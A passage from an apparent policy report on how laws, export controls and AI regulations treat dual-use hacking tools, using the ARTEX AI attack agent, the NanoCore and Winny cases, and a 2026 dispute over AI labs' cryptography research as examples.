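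| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any | Intent that someone use it for computer crime or, for suppliers, a belief that this is likely |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Those whose purpose is computer crime | Intent to prepare such a crime |
| Chinese Criminal Law, Article 285 | Those specially for intrusion or illegal control of computers | Intent to provide such a program |
| Chinese Criminal Law, Article 285 | Any | Knowledge that the recipient is committing such a crime |
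| US Code, title 18, section 2512 | Those primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications | Knowledge of this, or reason to know it |

### The treaty rules

The Budapest Convention of 2001 was the first international treaty on cybercrime. Article 6 requires its members to punish people who make, sell or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as illegal access. This applies only if the person acts without a legal right and intends the program to be used for such an offence. The article excludes work done for other purposes, such as authorised testing.

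The treaty's explanatory report describes the word "primarily" as a compromise. The drafters decided against covering only programs designed solely for crime, because they thought prosecutors could rarely prove that. They also decided against covering every program and relying on intent alone. They expected "primarily" to exclude most dual-use tools. An attacker who breaks in with an excluded tool still commits the separate offence of illegal access.

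EU Directive 2013/40 uses almost the same test. According to its preamble, a maker must directly intend the crime, so knowing that some users may misuse a tool isn't enough. Countries must allow sentences of at least two years for serious cases. Unlike the Budapest Convention, the directive does not require them to punish possession.

Article 11 of the UN cybercrime convention also follows the Budapest wording, including the exception for authorised testing. The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024, and about 70 governments had signed it by the end of 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, and signing alone doesn't oblige a country to create the offence.

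### Likely use in British law

British law goes further than the treaties. Under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, someone who supplies or offers a program commits an offence if they believe it is likely to be used for computer crime, even if they don't want that to happen. But someone who makes a program and keeps it is guilty only if they intend a crime.

The Act doesn't define "likely", and the word can mean very different things for a popular tool. Suppose 1,000 people download a program and each has a 2% chance of using it for a crime. Any one copy will probably never be used for a crime, but at least one almost certainly will. If that near-certainty were enough for a conviction, almost anyone who published a popular security tool could be guilty.

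In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service tells prosecutors to consider what the program does, whether it is widely used for legitimate purposes, whether it is sold through legitimate channels, and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it. Sending a tool to a vetted list of security professionals is better evidence of care than posting it openly. The last factor puts most open-source developers at a disadvantage, since they usually publish to everyone.

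Prosecutors have used section 3A against people with little claim to a legitimate purpose. Adam Mudd created the booter Titanium Stresser as a teenager and rented it out. Goncalo Esteves sold programs that hid malware from antivirus products. Both pleaded guilty to section 3A offences.

### Purpose in German and Chinese law

Germany's section 202c, in force since 2007, covers programs whose "purpose" is to commit certain computer offences. Security specialists feared that this would include ordinary testing tools. Three people, including a security company's manager and a university lecturer, challenged the law in the Federal Constitutional Court.

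In 2009 the court rejected their complaints as inadmissible because it thought the law did not threaten their work. It explained that the law covers a program only if somebody developed or modified it with the intention of committing such offences, and that intention must show outwardly, for example in the program's design or in advertising clearly aimed at illegal use. Being suitable for crime, or even particularly suitable, is not enough. The complainants also used malicious programs for authorised tests, but the court found that they were not preparing a crime by doing so.

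Article 285 of China's Criminal Law covers people who provide tools specially made for breaking into computers, and people who provide any tool to someone they know is using it for such a crime. A 2011 judicial interpretation includes among the special tools those that can bypass security measures and take data without authorisation. Under that interpretation, a case is generally serious enough to punish once a person has provided such a tool 20 times, a number that a developer who posts a program on a public website can pass within an hour.

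### American law and the NanoCore case

The United States has no general ban on hacking tools. When it joined the Budapest Convention, it reserved the right not to apply Article 6 to programs for damaging data or disrupting systems. Prosecutors who charge a toolmaker usually argue that the maker conspired with attackers or helped them.

Two Supreme Court cases address when a supplier joins a customer's criminal conspiracy. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court held that people who sold sugar and yeast to illegal distillers did not join the distillers' conspiracy just by knowing what the goods were for. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had encouraged a small-town doctor to buy far more morphine than his practice could need. Morphine, unlike sugar and yeast, was a restricted product, so the company had more reason to know that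 such large orders were illegal. Its sales methods also showed that it wanted the illegal trade to succeed. A toolmaker's advertising and customer support can be evidence that it wants its customers' crimes to succeed.

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling another person's Windows computer. It could record keystrokes, collect passwords and turn on a webcam. He sold it for $25 on HackForums, the forum where Mirai's source code later appeared. Buyers and others used it to infect, or try to infect, more than 100,000 computers.

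Huddleston told The Daily Beast in 2017 that he had meant NanoCore for people who needed cheap remote administration, and that he cut off customers he caught misusing it. That July he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions. He admitted that he had intended people to use NanoCore for illegal intrusions, and that he had helped another programmer sell a keystroke recorder by providing the software that managed its licences. In 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

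Huddleston's choice of market and his knowledge of his customers were central to the case, though it is often described as a prosecution for writing software. A company that sold a similar program to IT departments, and refused buyers who talked about hacking strangers, would be much harder to convict. Because Huddleston pleaded guilty, no jury or appeal court had to decide how much knowledge of misuse is enough to convict.

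American prosecutors can also use section 2512, which bans making or selling devices primarily useful for secretly intercepting communications. The ban fits spyware better than network scanners. Prosecutors used it against Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who had accidentally limited the spread of WannaCry. In 2019 he pleaded guilty to two charges over banking malware he had helped create years earlier, and a judge sentenced him to time served.

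### The Winny acquittal

Isamu Kaneko, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, released the file-sharing program Winny for free in 2002. Many people used it to copy films, music and games illegally. A court in Kyoto fined him 1.5 million yen in 2006 for helping two users infringe copyright. An appeal court acquitted him in 2009, and Japan's Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in 2011.

The Supreme Court held that a developer is guilty only if users commit a crime and the developer knew of and accepted that risk. The developer must have known either that a specific crime was about to happen or that there was a high probability that more than an exceptional few users would commit one. The mere possibility that some users might break the law is not enough. The appeal court had required proof that the developer encouraged illegal use, which the Supreme Court considered too strict.

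About 40% of the files on Winny appeared to be unauthorised copies, so the court agreed that illegal use went well beyond a few exceptional users. It acquitted Kaneko because prosecutors had not proved that he recognised and accepted such widespread illegal use. He had repeatedly warned users not to share files illegally. One of the five judges dissented, finding that Kaneko had known enough to be guilty.

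Kaneko and Huddleston both wrote programs that many people misused. Kaneko gave his away with warnings, while Huddleston sold his on a hacking forum and admitted that he intended illegal use. The comparison isn't exact, since the courts applied different laws and copying a film is much less serious than taking over a computer. Still, the two cases show why records of what a developer wrote to users can matter more than the number of crimes that followed.

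### How the tests apply to ARTEX

Penetration testers need software that breaks into networks, so ARTEX's ability to do this doesn't by itself make it a tool designed primarily for crime. Its author said the original aim was to help organisations test and improve their security, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). ARTEX doesn't hide its activity by default, which fits this account because hiding matters less to a tester than to a thief. So does its win in September at a Chinese competition for attack and defence agents, reported in 정's *韓 금융사 해킹 악용 정황 'ARTEX'는 中 AI 보안도구* (2026). A court would also want to know whether the code had functions that only a criminal needs.

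Someone who adapts a program primarily for crime can meet the treaties' design test even if its original developer did not. Constantin reports that American officials and experts say hackers adapted ARTEX for attacks, so those altered copies might meet the test.

Prosecutors would also have to prove intent under the treaty rules. In the statement Cox quotes, the tool's author describes malicious use as "entirely counter to my original intent", but the author wrote this after the attacks became public and had an obvious reason to deny responsibility. Earlier messages to and from users would be better evidence. Messages showing the author helping someone attack a bank could also support an American charge of aiding and abetting, while refusals of such requests would help the defence.

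The date of any warnings matters too, especially under the German and Japanese tests. 정, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the developer's side added a ban on intrusion and data theft after news of the bank attacks. A warning that was there from the first day would be stronger evidence of a legitimate purpose than one added later. ARTEX's page also reportedly told people not to use it on live systems, so dated copies of the page would help show what users could read and when.

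Under Britain's section 3A, the main issue would be how the author believed ARTEX was likely to be used. Under the prosecutors' guidance, it counts against the author that ARTEX was posted openly instead of given to vetted testers. The FBI dates misuse to at least August, and the author withdrew the tool on 8 October. The prosecution's case would be much stronger if the author learned of attacks in August and kept supplying the tool than if the author first heard of misuse when the banks were attacked.

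Counts of installations are weak evidence of what a tool's author believed. Poireault (2026) reports in *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* that Censys looked for other threats on 1,465 exposed ARTEX machines and found them on 155. The threats it looked for include Cobalt Strike, which security testers use, and a scanning platform that ARTEX's author maintains.

The percentage also depends on how one counts installations. About 650 of the machines were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, so there may have been closer to 815 distinct installations. If none of the 155 suspicious machines were in those blocks, they would make up 19% of the rest, compared with 10.6% of the full count. Either figure could matter under the Winny test, which depends on the proportion of users who commit crimes. But Censys collected this data after the withdrawal, so it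 can't show what the author knew in the summer.

The Winny ruling might be directly relevant, because Greig reports that attackers also used ARTEX against Japanese financial institutions. Japan's separate ban on malware seems to fit less well, because it covers programs that act against the wishes of the person whose computer runs them, and ARTEX does what its operator asks. Japanese prosecutors used that ban against the man who wrote ransomware with the help of chatbots.

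Chinese law may matter most if the author lives in China. More than 20 people almost certainly obtained ARTEX, so the number of recipients would not prevent a case. Prosecutors would still have to show that ARTEX was specially made for intrusion, or that the author knew particular users were committing crimes. The judicial interpretation emphasises tools that bypass security and take data without authorisation, which could help prosecutors on the first point. The author could answer that ARTEX was meant for systems whose owners had given permission.

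People who now distribute copies may be in a weaker legal position than the author was in July. They have learned from news reports and FBI warnings how attackers use ARTEX. That makes it easier to prove that they believed misuse was likely, which could be enough in Britain. The EU directive requires intent to commit a crime, which this knowledge doesn't prove. Under most of these laws, a researcher who gives colleagues a copy so they can learn to detect it has a good defence, but someone who advertises it to thieves does not.

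### Investigations after the bank attacks

South Korean police opened an investigation into the break-ins in early October, according to The Korea Times' *Police launch probe into recent cyber attacks at financial firms* (2026). They were examining whether one person or an organised group had carried out the attacks, according to Lee's *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). By early December, there were no public reports of charges against ARTEX's author for releasing the program.

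A foreign court might also never get to try an author who stayed in China, because Chinese law does not allow the extradition of Chinese citizens. China's foreign ministry said in October that it was not familiar with the bank case and that China opposes hacking, according to AsiaOne.

### AI tools made for sexual abuse

Legislators can more easily write a law against a tool whose only realistic use is abusive. Hacking tools can be used in authorised penetration tests, but an app that makes fake nude images of a classmate from a photo has no comparable legitimate use. A ban on such apps can apply before anyone proves what a particular customer did.

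In February 2025 the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included a new offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool made or adapted to create sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years. In December 2025 the government said it would also ban tools for making fake nude images, and in January 2026, during the controversy over Grok, it said it would do so through the same bill.

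Even laws against child abuse material need some protection for researchers, because someone who tests whether an image model can produce it may commit a crime if the test succeeds. In November 2025 the UK government proposed letting authorised AI developers and child protection groups carry out such tests. A general exception for anyone with good intentions would be riskier, because people who collect these images could pretend to be testers.

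The European Parliament voted in June 2025 to criminalise AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse offences, borrowing the test used for hacking tools. That wording works well for a model specially trained for abuse but badly for a general image editor, which may produce millions of sexualised images and still have mostly innocent uses.

Another EU measure deals with general tools more directly. In May 2026, negotiators from the Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, with a compliance date of 2 December. The ban covers AI systems sold for making child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers systems sold without reasonable safeguards against producing such material, so a company can't escape responsibility just by showing that most customers use its image editor for something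 else.

Applying the same rule to hacking tools would be much harder. An image service can block all requests to undress real people and lose few legitimate customers, but a security-testing framework that could not break into computers would be useless. Its developer could ask users for proof of permission, but an attacker could forge the proof or remove the check from an open-source copy.

### Security researchers' objections

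Many security researchers believe that tool offences discourage useful work even when nobody is convicted. After Germany passed section 202c in 2007, the developer of KisMAC, a program for testing wireless networks, stopped work on it and blamed the law. The researcher Stefan Esser removed exploit code for flaws in the programming language PHP from his website. Researchers had to guess what the law allowed until the 2009 court decision made clear that much legitimate work was safe.

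Independent researchers also complain that exceptions for "authorised" testing may not cover them. They often examine software they have bought or downloaded without asking its maker, who might refuse permission to avoid embarrassment. In 2024, more than 100 security researchers and organisations signed an open letter asking negotiators to better protect good-faith research in the UN convention. The final text protects work not intended for committing an offence, but it names only authorised testing and protection as examples.

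Prosecutors can reply that the need to prove a guilty intention or belief already protects honest researchers. A blanket exemption for anything labelled "research" would also protect people like Huddleston, who gave an innocent explanation for his product before pleading guilty. The known convictions under tool laws give this reply some support, because they mostly involve people who sold malware or attacks to criminals. But conviction counts leave out researchers who never published because they couldn't afford a lawyer.

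The legal risk is greater when a researcher tests someone else's live system, because laws against unauthorised access may apply even if the tool is legal. One programmer found a password in a company's software, used it to look into a database and helped expose a leak affecting about 700,000 people. In 2024 a German court fined him €3,000, and he lost his appeal.

Several governments have tried to reduce this risk. In 2022, the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. This is a policy, so a later administration can change it, and it doesn't prevent private lawsuits. Portugal went further in December 2025 and wrote an exemption into law for researchers who meet conditions such as reporting a flaw promptly and not seeking payment from the system's owner. In the same month, Britain's security minister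 said the government was working on a legal defence for researchers. Germany's justice ministry published a similar proposal in November 2024, but parliament did not pass it before the election the following February.

These protections mostly cover people who find and report flaws. They offer less to someone who publishes a framework like ARTEX. The publisher's legal position still depends on what they intended and knew.

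## Export controls, publication limits and duties on AI developers

Governments can also act before anyone commits a crime, for example by requiring a licence to export a tool or by making AI developers check for dangerous abilities before a release. These rules also apply to honest people, so most arguments about them concern how much defensive work they would block.

### The Wassenaar controls

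The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods should need export licences. Each country then writes the controls into its own law. In December 2013 the group added tools connected with "intrusion software". It defined intrusion software as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also takes data, changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

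The group was mainly worried about commercial spyware. Privacy International's *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements* cites FinFisher, which was allegedly used against 77 computers in Bahrain, including those of human rights lawyers and activists. But the definition fits an ordinary exploit just as well.

The controls covered the systems that create, deliver or operate intrusion software, but not the software itself. They also covered the "technology" for developing it, which in export law includes technical knowledge. A spyware company would therefore need a licence to sell its control console abroad, but a victim would not need one to carry an infected phone across a border. The control on knowledge caused more trouble, because defenders also need to know how an exploit works.

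### Why researchers opposed the 2015 draft

In May 2015 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed an American version. The Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) sets out a licence requirement for every destination except Canada, with almost no exceptions. The controlled items included penetration testing products and proprietary research on exploiting computers. Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything that contained or supported zero-day exploits or rootkits, which hide an intruder's presence.

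Suppose a researcher in Texas finds an unknown flaw in a German company's program and writes a short exploit to prove it is real. Under the draft, the researcher might have needed a licence to send the company the exploit and an explanation, and officials might have refused the licence because the flaw was a zero-day. The researcher might also have needed a licence to explain the exploit to a foreign colleague in the same office, because American law can treat that as an export.

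A BIS official, Randy Wheeler, said that finding and studying a flaw would not need a licence but that developing and testing an exploit would, according to Threatpost. That distinction is hard to follow in practice because researchers often write an exploit to check that a flaw matters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that officials could read the draft as covering vulnerability reports and fuzzing (feeding a program large amounts of odd input to see what breaks it). The British version affected neither activity. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, told BIS that the wording was vague and too broad, and that the agency's published clarifications had fixed neither problem.

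Some critics had money at stake, including Dave Aitel, whose company sold penetration testing tools. He told The Christian Science Monitor that these were "hostile rules towards security engineers and researchers". But objections also came from outside the companies that sold such tools. According to eWeek's *Tech Allies Lobby to Keep U.S. Rule From Fettering Security Research*, Google and Cisco criticised the draft, and BIS withdrew it in late July.

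### The 2017 exemptions and the 2021 rule

BIS had received almost 300 comments on the draft. The United States then negotiated changes with the other Wassenaar members instead of amending the draft itself, and the group published them in December 2017. Federal Register (2021) describes three of these changes. The group narrowed the controls on hardware and software to tools for "command and control", a phrase that describes an attacker's console better than a research program. It exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw or respond to an attack. It also exempted products that only provide basic software updates, which the old wording covered because they also deliver code to other people's machines.

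The American rule followed in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022, according to Mondaq's *BIS revises export controls on cybersecurity items used for malicious cyber activity*. It requires a licence for the listed items, with a broad exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The table below simplifies the text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*.

| Recipient | Can an exporter use the exception? |
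|---|---|
| Anyone in most countries | Yes |
| Anyone in certain embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea | No |
| Government bodies in listed countries, such as China and Russia | No, apart from narrow exceptions for a few friendlier places such as Israel and Taiwan |
| Private users in China, Russia and some other countries | Only for flaw reports, responses to attacks, and some tools for banks, insurers, hospitals and American subsidiaries |
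| Anyone the exporter has reason to know will attack systems without permission | No |

The Texan researcher could now send the exploit to Germany without asking for permission. Reporting a flaw to a government body in China is more complicated because ACE has no general exemption for such reports, although the separate 2017 exemption still covers the technical knowledge in them.

The rule restricts novices much less, because American export law does not cover software that its author has published for everyone. A company may need a licence to sell a closed attack tool to one customer in Beijing, but it needs none to post the same tool on a public website, where that customer can download it. Because ARTEX was published, it would have been exempt even if its author had been American. China is also not a Wassenaar member. The controls work better against spyware companies, which have government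 customers and a business to lose, than against the free tools that untrained attackers use.

### Source code as speech

Officials have a legal reason not to restrict published code, because it may count as protected speech. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued, arguing that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another.

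In 1999 a federal appeal panel agreed with him. It found that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they spoke. Officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse, and applicants had no guarantee of a prompt decision or a proper review in court. But the ruling never became binding precedent, because the court withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000, before the larger panel could do so.

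Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged US export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on his course website. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange information and ideas. The court also said judges must consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

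This protection has limits. In 2001 another appeal court accepted that code is speech but still upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The judges reasoned that the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed. The American government could make the same argument about a working exploit, and its case would be stronger the more the code let someone do without understanding it. A commented example that teaches how a flaw works is closer to Junger's course materials than is a finished program that only requires the user to enter a target and press a button.

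Open-weight AI models are harder to classify. Programmers can read source code to learn an idea, but nobody reads a model's billions of numerical weights for that purpose. The 1999 panel left open whether its reasoning applied to compiled programs, which people can't easily read either. A court would therefore probably be more likely to uphold a licence requirement for publishing weights than one for publishing exploit source code.

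### GitHub's removal of the Exchange exploit

The First Amendment restricts only governments, so a private website can remove code for its own reasons. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft patched several flaws that attackers were already exploiting in Exchange, its email server software. About a week later, a Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted exploit code for the flaws on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and GitHub removed it within hours.

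Many researchers protested the removal. Microsoft had already issued the patch, and GitHub hosted many exploits for other companies' products, so it looked as if Microsoft was protecting its own software. GitHub answered that attacks were under way and that its rules banned code for actively exploited flaws. Tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched. Jang's code needed some corrections before it would work, which would have stopped many novices but not the groups already attacking Exchange. The removal therefore probably mainly delayed people who could repair the code but not write the exploit from scratch. Others had copies, so the delay was probably not long.

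In April 2021, GitHub asked for comments on new rules, which it published that June. The rules explicitly allow exploits, malware samples and other dual-use security content. They ban using GitHub in direct support of an unlawful attack, for example to host instructions that malware fetches. If abuse of a dual-use project becomes very widespread, GitHub may restrict the project to disrupt an attack that relies on GitHub. It would usually require people to log in to see the project, and would remove it only as a last resort. The owner can appeal.

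Under these rules, ARTEX could probably have stayed on GitHub, because attackers were running their own installations and GitHub only supplied the software. Under a stricter policy, GitHub might have removed it in August, when fewer people had copies, about two months before its author did. That policy would also have allowed GitHub to remove legitimate testing tools.

### What AI laws ask about uplift

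The EU's AI Act puts its main duties in this area on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them by fining developers or restricting a model's sale.

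The Act sets no threshold, in deaths or money, above which a risk counts. A more detailed voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to consider whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or with large-scale cyberattacks. For both, they must consider whether it could help malicious people by "significantly lowering barriers to entry", which is close to uplift for novices, or by increasing the damage, which also covers uplift for experts. The code's list of possible tests includes studies that compare people with and without the model, but developers don't have to run one. Developers set their own limits for acceptable risk and must not release a model that exceeds them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused.

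California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on disclosure. It covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and has extra duties for those with over $500 million in annual revenue. These larger developers must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must publish the results of those assessments when they release a model. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law does not prescribe any test or let the state block a release, so a company could adopt a weak plan and still comply.

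New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

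| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | No fixed figure | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Almost the same as California |
| Testing | Required | Developer sets and publishes its own approach | Developer sets and publishes its own approach |
| Disclosure | Mainly to the Commission | To the public and the state | To the public and the state |
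| Power to restrict a model | Yes | No | No |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar to the California and New York laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says is the first such requirement in any state. An auditor can find that a company ignored its own plan, which a reader of the published plan usually can't. But the audit only checks the company's conduct and doesn't give the state power to block a model's release.

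### What the harm thresholds leave out

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a developer's model provides if the information is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The baseline is therefore something like a search engine, and a company can't excuse dangerous advice on the grounds that an open-weight model already gives it.

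The definition also treats weapons and cyberattacks differently. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, expert-level help from the model is enough. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a chatbot that talks a novice through one would not qualify.

Most of the attacks known to have involved AI would fall far below the law's $1 billion threshold. Throughput uplift does much of its damage through many smaller attacks. If a tool led to 1,000 extra break-ins costing $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but the law would not treat the tool as a catastrophic risk unless the break-ins formed one incident.

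The thresholds based on computing have a different weakness. Pilz and colleagues' figures for image recognition had better algorithms halving the computing needed for a given ability every nine months. If that rate held for language models, the computing needed to match a model at California's threshold would fall to a tenth in

$$9 \times \log_2 10 \approx 30 \text{ months}$$

A company could then build an equally capable model well below the threshold. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold or base it on test results, which are easier to dispute.

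### Open-weight models and agent frameworks

The EU exempts developers of open-weight models from some documentation requirements, unless the model poses systemic risk. California's SB 53 makes no exception for open weights. Both laws' duties suit hosted models much better, because developers can't recall published weights and so must do nearly all the useful safety work on an open-weight model before release.

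The laws also barely cover people who later alter a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's safeguards.

These rules mostly do not cover people who build agent frameworks without training a model. ARTEX involved no model training, so neither the EU's systemic-risk duties nor the American state laws would apply to its developer. A framework may count as an "AI system" under the EU Act, but the Act largely exempts free, open-source systems unless they fall into its high-risk or banned categories or must tell people that they are dealing with AI. SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. That exclusion would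 rarely help the developer of a model running inside ARTEX, because the model makes the main decisions.

The law therefore affects frameworks mainly by regulating the companies whose models they use. Under the EU code, developers should test their models with the kind of tools and scaffolding that an attacker could realistically have. A developer that tested its model only as a chatbot would miss much of the capability that ARTEX gives its users. This indirect approach works poorly when the framework runs on an open-weight model.

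### China's draft export controls

China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) published a draft on 16 October that would add 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. The ministry took public comments until 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they transfer any of these technologies to a foreign owner or license them for use abroad.

Two of the items concern hacking directly. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. The ministry's spokesperson said that non-state groups could use such technology to endanger national security. The restriction would cover work that defenders also do, so it could raise the objections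 that American researchers made in 2015.

The draft would also restrict general models and agents above certain limits. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a model would qualify if it used $10^{26}$ training calculations, had two trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best. An agent could qualify by coordinating at least 60 agents at once or by choosing reliably among 200 outside tools.

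These limits would cover several leading Chinese models if there were no exemption for technology that is already public. Kimi K3 is above the parameter limit and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but 荣 expects the rules to have no real effect on either because their weights are public. Companies could also keep offering restricted models abroad through apps and APIs. For new open-source releases, 谢 and 黄 describe automatic licences that would let a company export almost as soon as it files the paperwork.

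In its present form, the draft would therefore do little to slow the spread of open-weight models. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, after the registration requirement had begun. But a licence that is automatic now gives officials a way to intervene later if a particular release worries them.

Under the exemption, anyone may go on copying the published version of ARTEX, but the closed-source versions that its author plans could need a licence or fall under the ban, depending on how the ministry defines malicious code generation. As under American law, the controls do not cover the version that novices can get for free.

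### The dispute over cryptography research

In December 2026 a different argument began about unpublished research. Encryption protects online payments and private messages, and much of it depends on mathematical problems that no one knows how to solve quickly. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA of unexpectedly fast progress on such problems. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. One fear was that China might steal the results.

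According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted any further research limited to a small team working closely with the agency.

The companies replied on 5 December with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. They confirm that they separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some widely used encryption, and say these are not an immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings, are keeping their methods secret and are adding safeguards to stop their models helping people develop new attacks. They also argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The statement does not mention a request or announce a pause.

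Outsiders can't check much of this. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government has said which standards are affected or how badly. Without those details, rumours spread, including claims that somebody had completely broken the encryption that banks use.

There is a good case for keeping the methods secret. Replacing encryption takes much longer than installing a patch. The two companies don't expect to finish moving their own systems to standards designed to withstand quantum computers until the first half of 2027, and most organisations will probably be slower. A published attack could reach novices long before then if someone turned it into an easy-to-use program, as volunteers did with EternalBlue. But EternalBlue leaked from the NSA itself, so keeping the work within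 a small group close to the agency would reduce the risk of a leak, not remove it.

The case for stopping the research is weaker. A pause at two or three American companies would give defenders more time only if nobody else was close to the same results. If another laboratory was close, the pause would mostly deprive defenders of advance warning. Outsiders don't know how close other laboratories are, and the companies have a commercial interest in continuing.

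The request also shows how informal American control of AI can be. An order forbidding the companies to publish their mathematics would invite a legal challenge like Bernstein's, but a private request that they accept never reaches a court. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, a power that none of the state laws provides, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports of a requested pause and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).
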